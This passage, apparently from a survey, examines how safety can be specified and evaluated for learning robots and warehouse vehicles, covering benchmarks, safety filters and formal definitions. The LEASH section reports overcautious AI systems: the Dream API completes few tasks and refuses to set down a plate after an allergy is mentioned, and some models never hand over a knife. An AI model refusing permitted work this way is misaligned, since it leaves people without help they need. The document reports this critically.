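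In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied temporal logic to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Their version of the logic gives both a pass or fail and the margin by which a constraint is met or broken. With a limit of 200 N on contact force, a contact of 201 N fails by 1 N and one of 500 N fails by 300 N. They scored simulated tasks against eight kinds of constraint, including limits on contact force, joint torque and the tilt of a held object.

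The fifteen policies that completed more than 90% of the tabletop tasks each broke a rule in 18% to 28% of runs. In kitchen tasks, policies broke a rule in 38% to 56% of their successful runs, depending on the policy. Some violations are minor, since pushing a neighbouring object by more than 5 mm counts as one. In a small follow-up, training one policy on the resulting safety labels raised its share of safe runs from 85.0% to 90.8%.

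Whether a constraint should apply can also depend on the task. A robot can't put a bottle in a wine rack without tilting it, so Fan and colleagues switch off the tilt limit for such tasks. If the task has a second part, the limit stays off for that part too, and the evaluation can miss a real violation. The eight constraints also don't cover people nearby, heat damage or actual spills.

### Learning constraints from people

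Designers who can't write a constraint may be able to learn it from demonstrations. Suppose an expert driver always takes a 20-second route to avoid a corridor that would take 12 seconds. The corridor has a wet patch and a glass door. If the driver wants to save time, something in the corridor must be off limits, but it could be the patch, the door or both. The demonstrations therefore don't show whether a new route that crosses the patch but avoids the door is allowed.

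More generally, a set of forbidden states explains the demonstrations if no demonstrated route enters it and every faster route does. Any larger set that still avoids the demonstrated routes explains them equally well, even the set of all places the driver never went. A demonstration through the glass door would show that the door is allowed, but no number of detours can show that the patch is dangerous. All of these explanations are wrong if the driver takes the detour out of habit.

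Feedback on the robot's own behaviour can resolve some of this ambiguity. But *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) points out that feedback on physical runs is expensive to collect, and that unsafe exploration, unlike text generation, has physical consequences.

Another approach is to learn the failure set as a classifier. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) does this with a world model, a learned simulator that compresses camera images into a list of numbers $z$, the latent state, and predicts how they will change. The failure set is

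$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{latent}} = \{z \mid \ell(z) < 0\},$$

where $\ell$ is the classifier's output. A safety filter then uses reachability analysis on the futures that the world model predicts. *AnySafe* (2025) extends the idea so that a user can specify a constraint at run time by supplying an image of what to avoid.

Latent safety filters can handle failures that are hard to put into equations, but they depend on what information the world model retains. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) notes that a safe and an unsafe state can share one latent state. If the filter cannot distinguish a full cup from an empty one, it must either let the robot carry both over a laptop or forbid both.

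The predictions can also be wrong. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that in unfamiliar situations these filters can miss even failures they have learned to recognise. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes a filter that uses recent prediction errors to set a range of possible latent states, then assumes the most dangerous state in that range. This makes the robot more cautious when its predictions are poor, but the filter still can't detect a hazard that the classifier never learned.

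### Robots that judge hazards by common sense

Large language and vision models already encode some knowledge of everyday hazards, so they might fill gaps in a written specification. Sermanet and colleagues test this with the ASIMOV benchmark, which uses scenes and hospital injury reports to generate situations and possible instructions. The model must classify each instruction as undesirable or not. With the best "constitution", a set of written rules in the model's prompt, its answers matched human judgements 84.3% of the time.

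A language model can also improve the rules by inventing a case in which a rule gives the wrong result, amending the rule, and repeating this until it finds no more such cases. This raised one constitution's agreement with people from 68.7% to 80.6%. However, the model's failure to find more cases doesn't prove that none exist.

Models are worse at applying such knowledge to a particular machine. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested the leading models of September 2025 on a second version of the benchmark. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury in an average of 92.3% of written scenarios, but all three did worse on video. In another test, models received a robot's limits, such as the heaviest object it can lift, and had to point to suitable objects in a picture. They broke the limits in 38.6% to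 75% of cases. After training on just 200 examples, one model broke them less often than any of the others. Jindal and colleagues removed cases on which human raters disagreed, so the scores are weak evidence of how models handle contested cases.

*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models that controlled robot arms directly, on 92 simulated tasks and 13 physical ones. In one task, the robot was told to put a phone in water, which it should refuse to do. In another, a cat jumped into the basket where the robot was about to put a dumbbell. The paper counted near misses as harm, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand.

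LEASH adds a second model that uses camera images and a written safety policy to check the instruction, each proposed action and certain irreversible steps, such as opening the gripper.

| Model | Harm in simulation | With LEASH | Harm on physical robot | With LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
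| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | Not tested | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The checks clearly help on these tasks, but 13 runs without harm are compatible with a harm rate of up to about 21%. Zhu and colleagues also wrote the tasks and the safety policy, so the results provide little evidence about hazards they didn't think of.

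Some systems avoided harm by doing very little. The Dream API, a commercial robot-control service, caused no harm in 39 simulated runs but safely completed its task in only 28% of them. After a user mentioned a peanut allergy, it would not put down a plate. On the physical robot, four of the five models never managed to hand a person a small knife or move a cleaver around someone's hand, with or without LEASH. Such excessive caution could leave a person without help they need.

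Developers can also train safety into the model. SafeVLA, a 2025 method, does this with constrained reinforcement learning, assigning a cost to violations. *VLSA* (2025) argues that such training treats safety as a soft objective and doesn't enforce any boundary once the robot is in use. *ShieldVLA* (2026) describes a method that learns which states are safe from a vision-language model's scores instead of hand-labelled costs. It reports safety costs 57% lower than SafeVLA's on average, and a success rate 13 percentage points higher. But if the scoring model fails to detect a hazard, the training will omit it too.

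Google's guidance does not treat this approach as a guarantee. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model stops a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and restarts it once the area is clear. But Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids using the model in safety-critical applications, and its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says that stopping for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

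### Intended objectives and human intervention

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez's definition also requires a correct objective and a way for people to intervene. They connect both requirements to Norbert Wiener's warning that if we can't interfere with a machine, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". In Wiener's warning, the right purpose matters most when nobody can intervene, but their definition always requires both the right purpose and a way to intervene.

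One objection to the first demand is that it makes "safe" mean "good in every way". A vehicle that delivers boxes to the wrong shelf has the wrong objective but may endanger nobody, so calling it unsafe blurs the difference between a useless vehicle and a dangerous one. The reply is that obeying the wrong constraint does not ensure safety, since a vehicle can follow a rule about walls perfectly and still run over a worker's foot.

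Both points can be right if the demand applies to the constraints and not to the whole objective. Let $\mathcal{F}_{\text{written}}$ be the outcomes that the specification forbids, and $\mathcal{F}_{\text{intended}}$ the harmful outcomes that people want to prevent. The specification then has to satisfy

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{intended}} \subseteq \mathcal{F}_{\text{written}}.$$

Delivering to the wrong shelf belongs to neither set unless it causes harm. The reward still affects safety because learning exploits gaps in the constraints. If the fastest route passes over a worker's foot and no constraint forbids it, a reward for speed favours that route.

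The requirement that people be able to intervene is easier to separate from general goodness, because designers can write it as another constraint. For example, the vehicle must come to rest within three seconds after someone presses the stop button. A working button isn't enough, because on the dusty floor the vehicle needs 5 m to stop from 4 m/s, and it travels another 4 m if the person takes one second to react.

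The robot could ask for help instead of waiting for someone to notice the danger. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes ASIMOV-Agentic, a new benchmark that tests whether a model requests human intervention when it is uncertain and refuses unsafe commands. Timing remains difficult. In the 2025 tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment when someone could prevent an injury was wrong by about 0.75 seconds on average, during which the vehicle travels 3 m.

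### Perceived safety

People can feel unsafe around a robot that never injures anyone. If the vehicle passes workers at full speed and always misses them by 10 cm, it satisfies a ban on contact, but workers may still avoid the aisle. The workshop's participants list perceived safety among the abstract properties that specification languages still need to capture. They also think a model that predicts correctly for the wrong reasons should count as unsafe.

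Designers can use a measurable substitute for workers' sense of safety, such as a minimum passing distance of one metre, and ask workers whether it is enough. But workers react differently, and their reactions can change as they get used to the machine. Feeling safe is also poor evidence of physical safety, since a slow, quiet vehicle with worn brakes may not alarm anyone.

### Evidence that a specification is complete enough

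No test can prove that a list of hazards is complete, but engineers can estimate how many are missing by having two teams list hazards independently. Suppose one team finds 40, the other finds 50, and 25 appear on both lists. The second team found 25 of the first team's 40, or 62.5%. If it found the same share of all hazards, there are about $50/0.625 = 80$ in total. The two lists together contain 65, so about 15 are missing. Teams with similar training tend to overlook the same hazards, which makes this estimate too low.

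Searching for harmful cases before deployment can reveal further gaps. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team (2025) looks for violations of physical and semantic constraints in generated video, so the search puts nobody at risk. The team checked the method against more than 1,600 real-world evaluations of eight versions of its policies. But those evaluations covered only five tasks, and a video model may not generate the hazards found in a particular warehouse.

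The evidence also has to match the intended use. *From bits to atoms* (2026) concludes from a survey of benchmarks that general common sense is not enough for specialised settings. *ARC* (2026), which promotes its own certification framework, argues that ASIMOV-Agentic does not address what a specific robot may do at a specific site. This criticism seems fair because a warehouse and a hospital can need different rules for the same robot.

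Once the robot is in use, the most direct evidence comes from checking whether each incident or near miss broke a written rule. If all of 300 randomly chosen incidents broke a rule, engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such incidents fall outside the specification. The reports must come from the people affected, because a monitor that records only rule violations cannot reveal a missing rule. Engineers should also ask people to judge a sample of the actions that the rules blocked, since a specification that forbids every action would pass all the other tests.

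## What a formal definition of safe learning would have to state

People who agreed on a list of harms could still disagree about whether a vehicle had learned safely. A hypothetical record shows how much the definitions of safe learning differ.

The warehouse vehicle hits the wall in 12 of 10,000 training runs, all within the first 500. Its designers then freeze the policy and test it for 3,000 runs on the same floor, with no collisions. Each run ends at the first contact, so the average number of collisions per run equals the fraction of runs with a collision. That average is 0.0012 over all of training but 0.024 over the first 500 runs. For the finished policy, the $3/n$ rule gives an upper bound on the average of about 0.001 with 95% confidence. The designers have set a limit of 0.005 collisions per run.

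### Verdicts on one record

| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all training runs is at most 0.005 | Safe | The average is 0.0012 |
| Every policy used in training averages at most 0.005 | Unsafe | The first 500 runs average 0.024 |
| Trained policy has an average, or a chance of collision, of at most 0.005 | Safe | The 95% bound is about 0.001 |
| No collisions at all, including in training | Unsafe | There were 12 |
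| Chance of any collision during the whole of training is at most 0.005 | Probably unsafe | Under this definition, at most one training in 200 would contain a collision |
| Trained policy never collides | Undecided | No number of clean runs proves a rate of zero |
| Vehicle always keeps a way out | Unsafe in training, undecided afterwards | Before each collision it had lost its last way out, and the tests cover only some states |
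| Vehicle explores without irreversible mistakes | Undecided | Nobody recorded whether it could drive away from the wall |
| New policy is unlikely to be worse than the old one | Undecided | There are no figures for an old policy |
| Trained policy is safe on other floors | Undecided | All the tests used one floor |
| Risk of harm is acceptably low | Undecided | Nobody recorded the damage or whether people were nearby |
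| Vehicle is safe against an attacker | Undecided | No test included an attack |

Bad luck alone does not explain the early collisions. If every policy in the first 500 runs had a collision rate of 0.005 or less, the chance of 12 or more collisions would be below one in 80,000. The average over all of training hides this because the 9,500 later runs offset the early excess.

More clean runs on the same floor would not confirm any of the undecided definitions. Most depend on other information, such as the force of each impact or how the vehicle behaves on a wet floor.

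### What the definition has to fix

The disagreements in the table come from things that the word "safe" leaves open. A full definition has to settle at least six:

1. Which outcomes count as harm, and whether they share one limit. The record counts a scraped bumper and a crushed foot as one collision each. *Science of Safe AI* notes that safety can involve several criteria with no common scale, so one number may not be enough.
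2. How strongly the definition excludes harm. The training record meets a limit of 0.005 on the average but not a ban on collisions.
3. Over what period the condition applies. The same limit of 0.005 gives opposite verdicts for the whole of training and for its first 500 runs. If the vehicle retrains tonight, the 3,000 tests describe a policy that is no longer in use.
4. In which environments, and against which attackers, the condition must hold.
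5. What the designers may assume at the start.
6. What "the system" includes.

Starting knowledge matters because every method for guaranteeing safety during learning needs some. If the warehouse's designers had known the lowest deceleration the floor allows, they might have avoided all 12 collisions. Comparing two learning methods only by their collisions therefore favours the one that started with more knowledge.

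Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write down how assumptions connect a proof to a real machine:

$$(m, x \models \hat{G}) \;\wedge\; (u \models A) \;\Rightarrow\; (w, e \models G).$$

Here $m$ is the model, $x$ is the data and other material from the design stage, $w$ is the real system, $e$ is its environment, and $u$ stands for all four together. The symbol $\models$ means "satisfies". If the model has property $\hat{G}$ and the assumption $A$ is true, the real system has property $G$. For the vehicle, $\hat{G}$ might be the property, proved for the model, that it never hits the wall, and $A$ the assumption that the real floor allows a deceleration of at least 1.6 m/s². If a wet floor makes $A$ false, the proof is still correct, but it no longer applies to the real vehicle.

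Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024. When they labelled the assumptions by subject, 53.8% of the labels concerned modelling and only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception. Few assumptions concerned neural networks, even though many of the systems used them. Many of the safety guarantees hold only when the system starts in certain states, so two methods that both count as "safe" may cover different situations. The survey excluded research on security and on interaction with people, so it can't show how well papers in those fields state their assumptions.

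Whether a system is judged safe can also depend on what "the system" includes. Suppose an operator pressed the stop button in 40 of the 3,000 test runs and prevented a collision each time. The vehicle and operator together had no collisions, but the vehicle alone would have had a collision rate of 0.013, well above the limit. The same ambiguity arises if a safety filter was on during the tests.

A designer can also build safety into the set of available actions. In *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026), the learner chooses among a fixed set of controllers for a hovering quadcopter. One Lyapunov function covers all of them, so the quadcopter stays in its safe set however the learner switches between them. The guarantee holds during both exploration and deployment without a filter, but only under the nominal model. The proof therefore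 certifies the set of controllers, and the learned policy affects only how well the quadcopter flies.

### Two probabilities in one guarantee

Chance affects learning in two places. Unlucky data can produce a bad policy, and a good policy can still have an unlucky run. A full guarantee about a learner therefore contains one probability inside another:

$$\Pr_{D}\Big(\Pr_{\tau}\big(\text{collision} \mid \pi_D\big) \le \varepsilon\Big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

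$D$ is the training data together with any random choices the algorithm makes, $\pi_D$ is the resulting policy, and $\tau$ is a run of that policy. The number $\varepsilon$ limits how often an acceptable policy may fail, and $\delta$ limits the chance that training produces an unacceptable one.

Suppose that every policy trained with method A collides on 1% of its runs. Method B usually produces a policy that never collides, but one training in 100 produces a policy that always collides. Averaged over trainings and runs, both methods have a collision rate of 1%. But a warehouse that trains one policy and copies it to its whole fleet would get occasional collisions with method A, and a 1% chance that every vehicle collides on every run with method B.

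Training results can vary this much in practice. In the wheeled-vehicle test by Yun and colleagues, the Lagrangian method averaged 30% safe runs across ten trained policies, but the worst policy had no safe runs in 1,000 attempts. All ten policies trained using SAC with a large penalty passed the test, but this result is still compatible with a chance of up to 26% that the next trained policy would fail it.

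The invented record contains 3,000 test runs but only one training run. The test runs support $\varepsilon = 0.001$ for this policy with 95% confidence, but a single training run is very weak evidence about $\delta$. Someone who buys the trained vehicle may need only $\varepsilon$, while a company that trains a new policy for every warehouse also needs $\delta$.

Many definitions include only one of these probabilities. The $\delta$ of Koller and colleagues covers only the data, because their system has no random disturbances. The formulations surveyed by Wachi and colleagues cover only the runs of a fixed policy. The Seldonian requirement includes both levels when $g$ measures average harm, but the inner one is then an average, not a probability.

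For collisions during training, the outer probability is enough, because the training runs are part of $D$. The definition can limit the probability that $D$ contains a collision. It must also state whether $\delta$ applies to each update or to all of them together, since the risk accumulates across updates.

### Why safety needs a progress requirement

A vehicle that learned by run 500 never to move again would deliver nothing, but it would also produce the invented record, with no collisions in the remaining 9,500 training runs or in the 3,000 tests.

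*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) distinguishes two kinds of requirement for programs that run several processes at once. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. Lamport later described these as what a program is allowed to do and what it must eventually do.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of runs. A property $P$ is a safety property if every run outside it contains a point of no return:

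$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \text{there is an } i \text{ such that } \sigma_i\beta \notin P \text{ for every } \beta.$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the first $i$ states of the run $\sigma$, and $\beta$ is any way of continuing from there. "The vehicle never touches the wall" is a safety property because nothing that happens after a contact can undo it. A liveness property has no such point:

$$\text{for every finite beginning } \alpha \text{ there is a } \beta \text{ such that } \alpha\beta \in P.$$

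"The vehicle eventually delivers its box" is a liveness property, because however long the box has been waiting, it might still arrive.

Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In the earlier rule that the vehicle must drive slowly until the aisle is clear, the safety part is that the vehicle doesn't speed up before the aisle clears. The liveness part is that the aisle eventually clears, which weak "until" does not require.

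A safety property cannot require that something eventually happens. A vehicle parked clear of the wall therefore satisfies any ban on collisions and any limit on their average number or probability. Standing still isn't always safe, though. A drone can't stop in mid-air without power, and a robotaxi that stops in its lane may block a fire engine.

Most definitions set no minimum for progress. They only require the learner to maximize its reward, such as the number of boxes delivered, within the safety limit. If parking is the only policy that the method can certify, then parking counts as the best policy even though it delivers no boxes.

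A liveness requirement is not enough in practice either, because no finite test can show that a box will never arrive. Designers can fix this by adding a deadline, such as delivery within 60 seconds. The requirement then becomes a safety property by Alpern and Schneider's definition, because a delivery that misses the deadline cannot later become punctual. But late deliveries and collisions are different failures, so they need separate limits. The delivery vehicle in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* had separate limits of this kind.

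Limits on averages and probabilities fall outside this classification because they concern all possible runs together. No single run is enough to show that a policy averages more than 0.005 collisions. A common definition must therefore state which runs are acceptable and how often they must occur.

For a trained policy, these pieces could fit together as follows:

$$\Pr_{D}\Big(\Pr_{\tau}(\text{harm}_i) \le \varepsilon_i \;\text{ and }\; \Pr_{\tau}(\text{late}) \le \varepsilon_{\text{late}} \;\text{ for all } i,\; e \in \mathcal{E},\; \nu \in \mathcal{N}\Big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

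Each kind of harm $i$ has its own limit. $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of environments, and $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of permitted attacks. For example, $\mathcal{E}$ could contain every floor that allows a deceleration of at least 1.6 m/s², and $\mathcal{N}$ every distance error of up to 0.4 m. A separate condition would limit harm during training. The designers would also have to list their starting knowledge and state whether the runs $\tau$ include a filter or a supervisor.

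### Existing attempts at a common framework

Brunke and colleagues wrote their problem statement to cover both control theory and reinforcement learning. They describe safe learning control as a mapping

$$(\mathcal{P}, \mathcal{D}) \mapsto \pi$$

from prior knowledge $\mathcal{P}$ and data $\mathcal{D}$ to a policy. The prior knowledge concerns the dynamics, the constraints and the task, any of which may be partly unknown. The policy then has to meet the constraints at one of their three levels of safety.

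Of the frameworks, this one states most clearly what the designers know at the start. But its constraints apply to a run of the resulting policy, over a fixed number of steps. Brunke and colleagues want safety during learning too, yet the formula places no condition on the runs that produced $\mathcal{D}$. The same final policy would be a solution however many collisions the data contained. The data also have no probability distribution, so the formula can't express $\delta$. The disturbances come from a fixed distribution, so the formula doesn't cover an attacker who chooses them.

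The survey by Wachi and colleagues reduces six of its seven formulations to two general problems, which limit the cost at each step either on average or with certainty. This usefully simplifies how strongly a constraint excludes harm, but it covers little else. Both problems concern a fixed policy in one environment, and neither includes the designers' starting knowledge. The survey covers safety during training only in its table of algorithms, as something for users to consider when they choose one. It also lists constraints outside its framework, including returnability, limits on the variance of the return, and rules written in formal or natural language.

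Assume-guarantee contracts take a different approach. The idea comes from software engineering, and *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Dynamical Systems* (2020) extends it to physical systems, with assumptions about a system's inputs and guarantees about its outputs. *ScenicProver* (2025), a verification framework for systems with learned components, writes a contract as a pair $(\mathcal{A}, \mathcal{G})$ of temporal-logic formulas. A run $\tau$ satisfies the contract if

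$$\tau \models (\mathcal{A} \Rightarrow \mathcal{G}),$$

and the framework estimates the probability that a random run does so.

Contracts can describe a system made of several parts. The vehicle's sensor might guarantee distance errors of at most 0.4 m if the lights are on. Its filter might guarantee no collisions if errors are at most 0.4 m and the floor allows braking at 1.6 m/s². Together they guarantee no collisions in a lit warehouse with such a floor. *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (2017) extends contracts to requirements that need only hold with a certain probability. If the sensor and the filter each meet their contracts on 99.9% of runs, both meet them on at least 99.8%. An operator can have a contract too, if someone can state how quickly and reliably the operator reacts.

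Because the contract is an implication, it holds whenever its assumption is false. Suppose the floor is wet on 10% of runs, and the vehicle crashes on all of those runs but never on the others. A contract that requires no collisions on dry floors then holds on 100% of runs. Designers also need a contract for wet floors, or at least a limit on how often the assumption may be false.

Compared item by item, the frameworks cover the following:

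| Item | Safe learning control | Two general problems | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Constraint functions | A cost at each step | Formulas about a run |
| Strength | All three levels | Average or certainty | Certainty or probability |
| Training and updates | Not constrained | Not constrained | Not constrained |
| Environments | One, with random disturbances | One, with fixed probabilities | Any that the assumption describes |
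| Attackers | No | No | Only if the assumption describes them |
| Starting knowledge | Yes | No | Only as assumptions |
| Filter or people | Filter possible | Policy only | Each can have a contract |
| Probability over training data | No | No | No |
| Progress | In the objective, with no minimum | In the objective, with no minimum | Can be part of the guarantee |

Contracts leave the fewest gaps, but they describe a component's behaviour without covering how it came about. A designer could treat the learning algorithm as a component, with data as its input and a policy as its output. Its contract could then include $\delta$ and a limit on harm during training.

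Newer work has partly closed some of these gaps. In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Rao and Jayanth (2026) combine reward and safety in one value function, which estimates how well the system can do from each state. They prove that the policy stays safe at all times once learning has converged. Like the "C" mark in the survey, this guarantee would not cover the 12 early collisions. Their experiments with neural networks had close to zero violations in testing, which is weaker than the theorem's guarantee of none.

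*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a "living assurance specification", a single traceable collection of requirements and assumptions for testing, verification and monitoring throughout a system's life. Large AI models would draft the specification's formulas from regulations, incident reports and other documents. The paper also recommends consistency checks and human review, because a formula can be well formed and still misrepresent its source or omit an important exception.

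Changing the specification also affects old evidence. If workers report near misses and the designers add "passing within 10 cm of a person" to the list of harms, the 3,000 clean tests no longer show that the vehicle is safe. Engineers can check those runs against the new rule only if they kept the positions and speeds of the vehicle and everyone near it.
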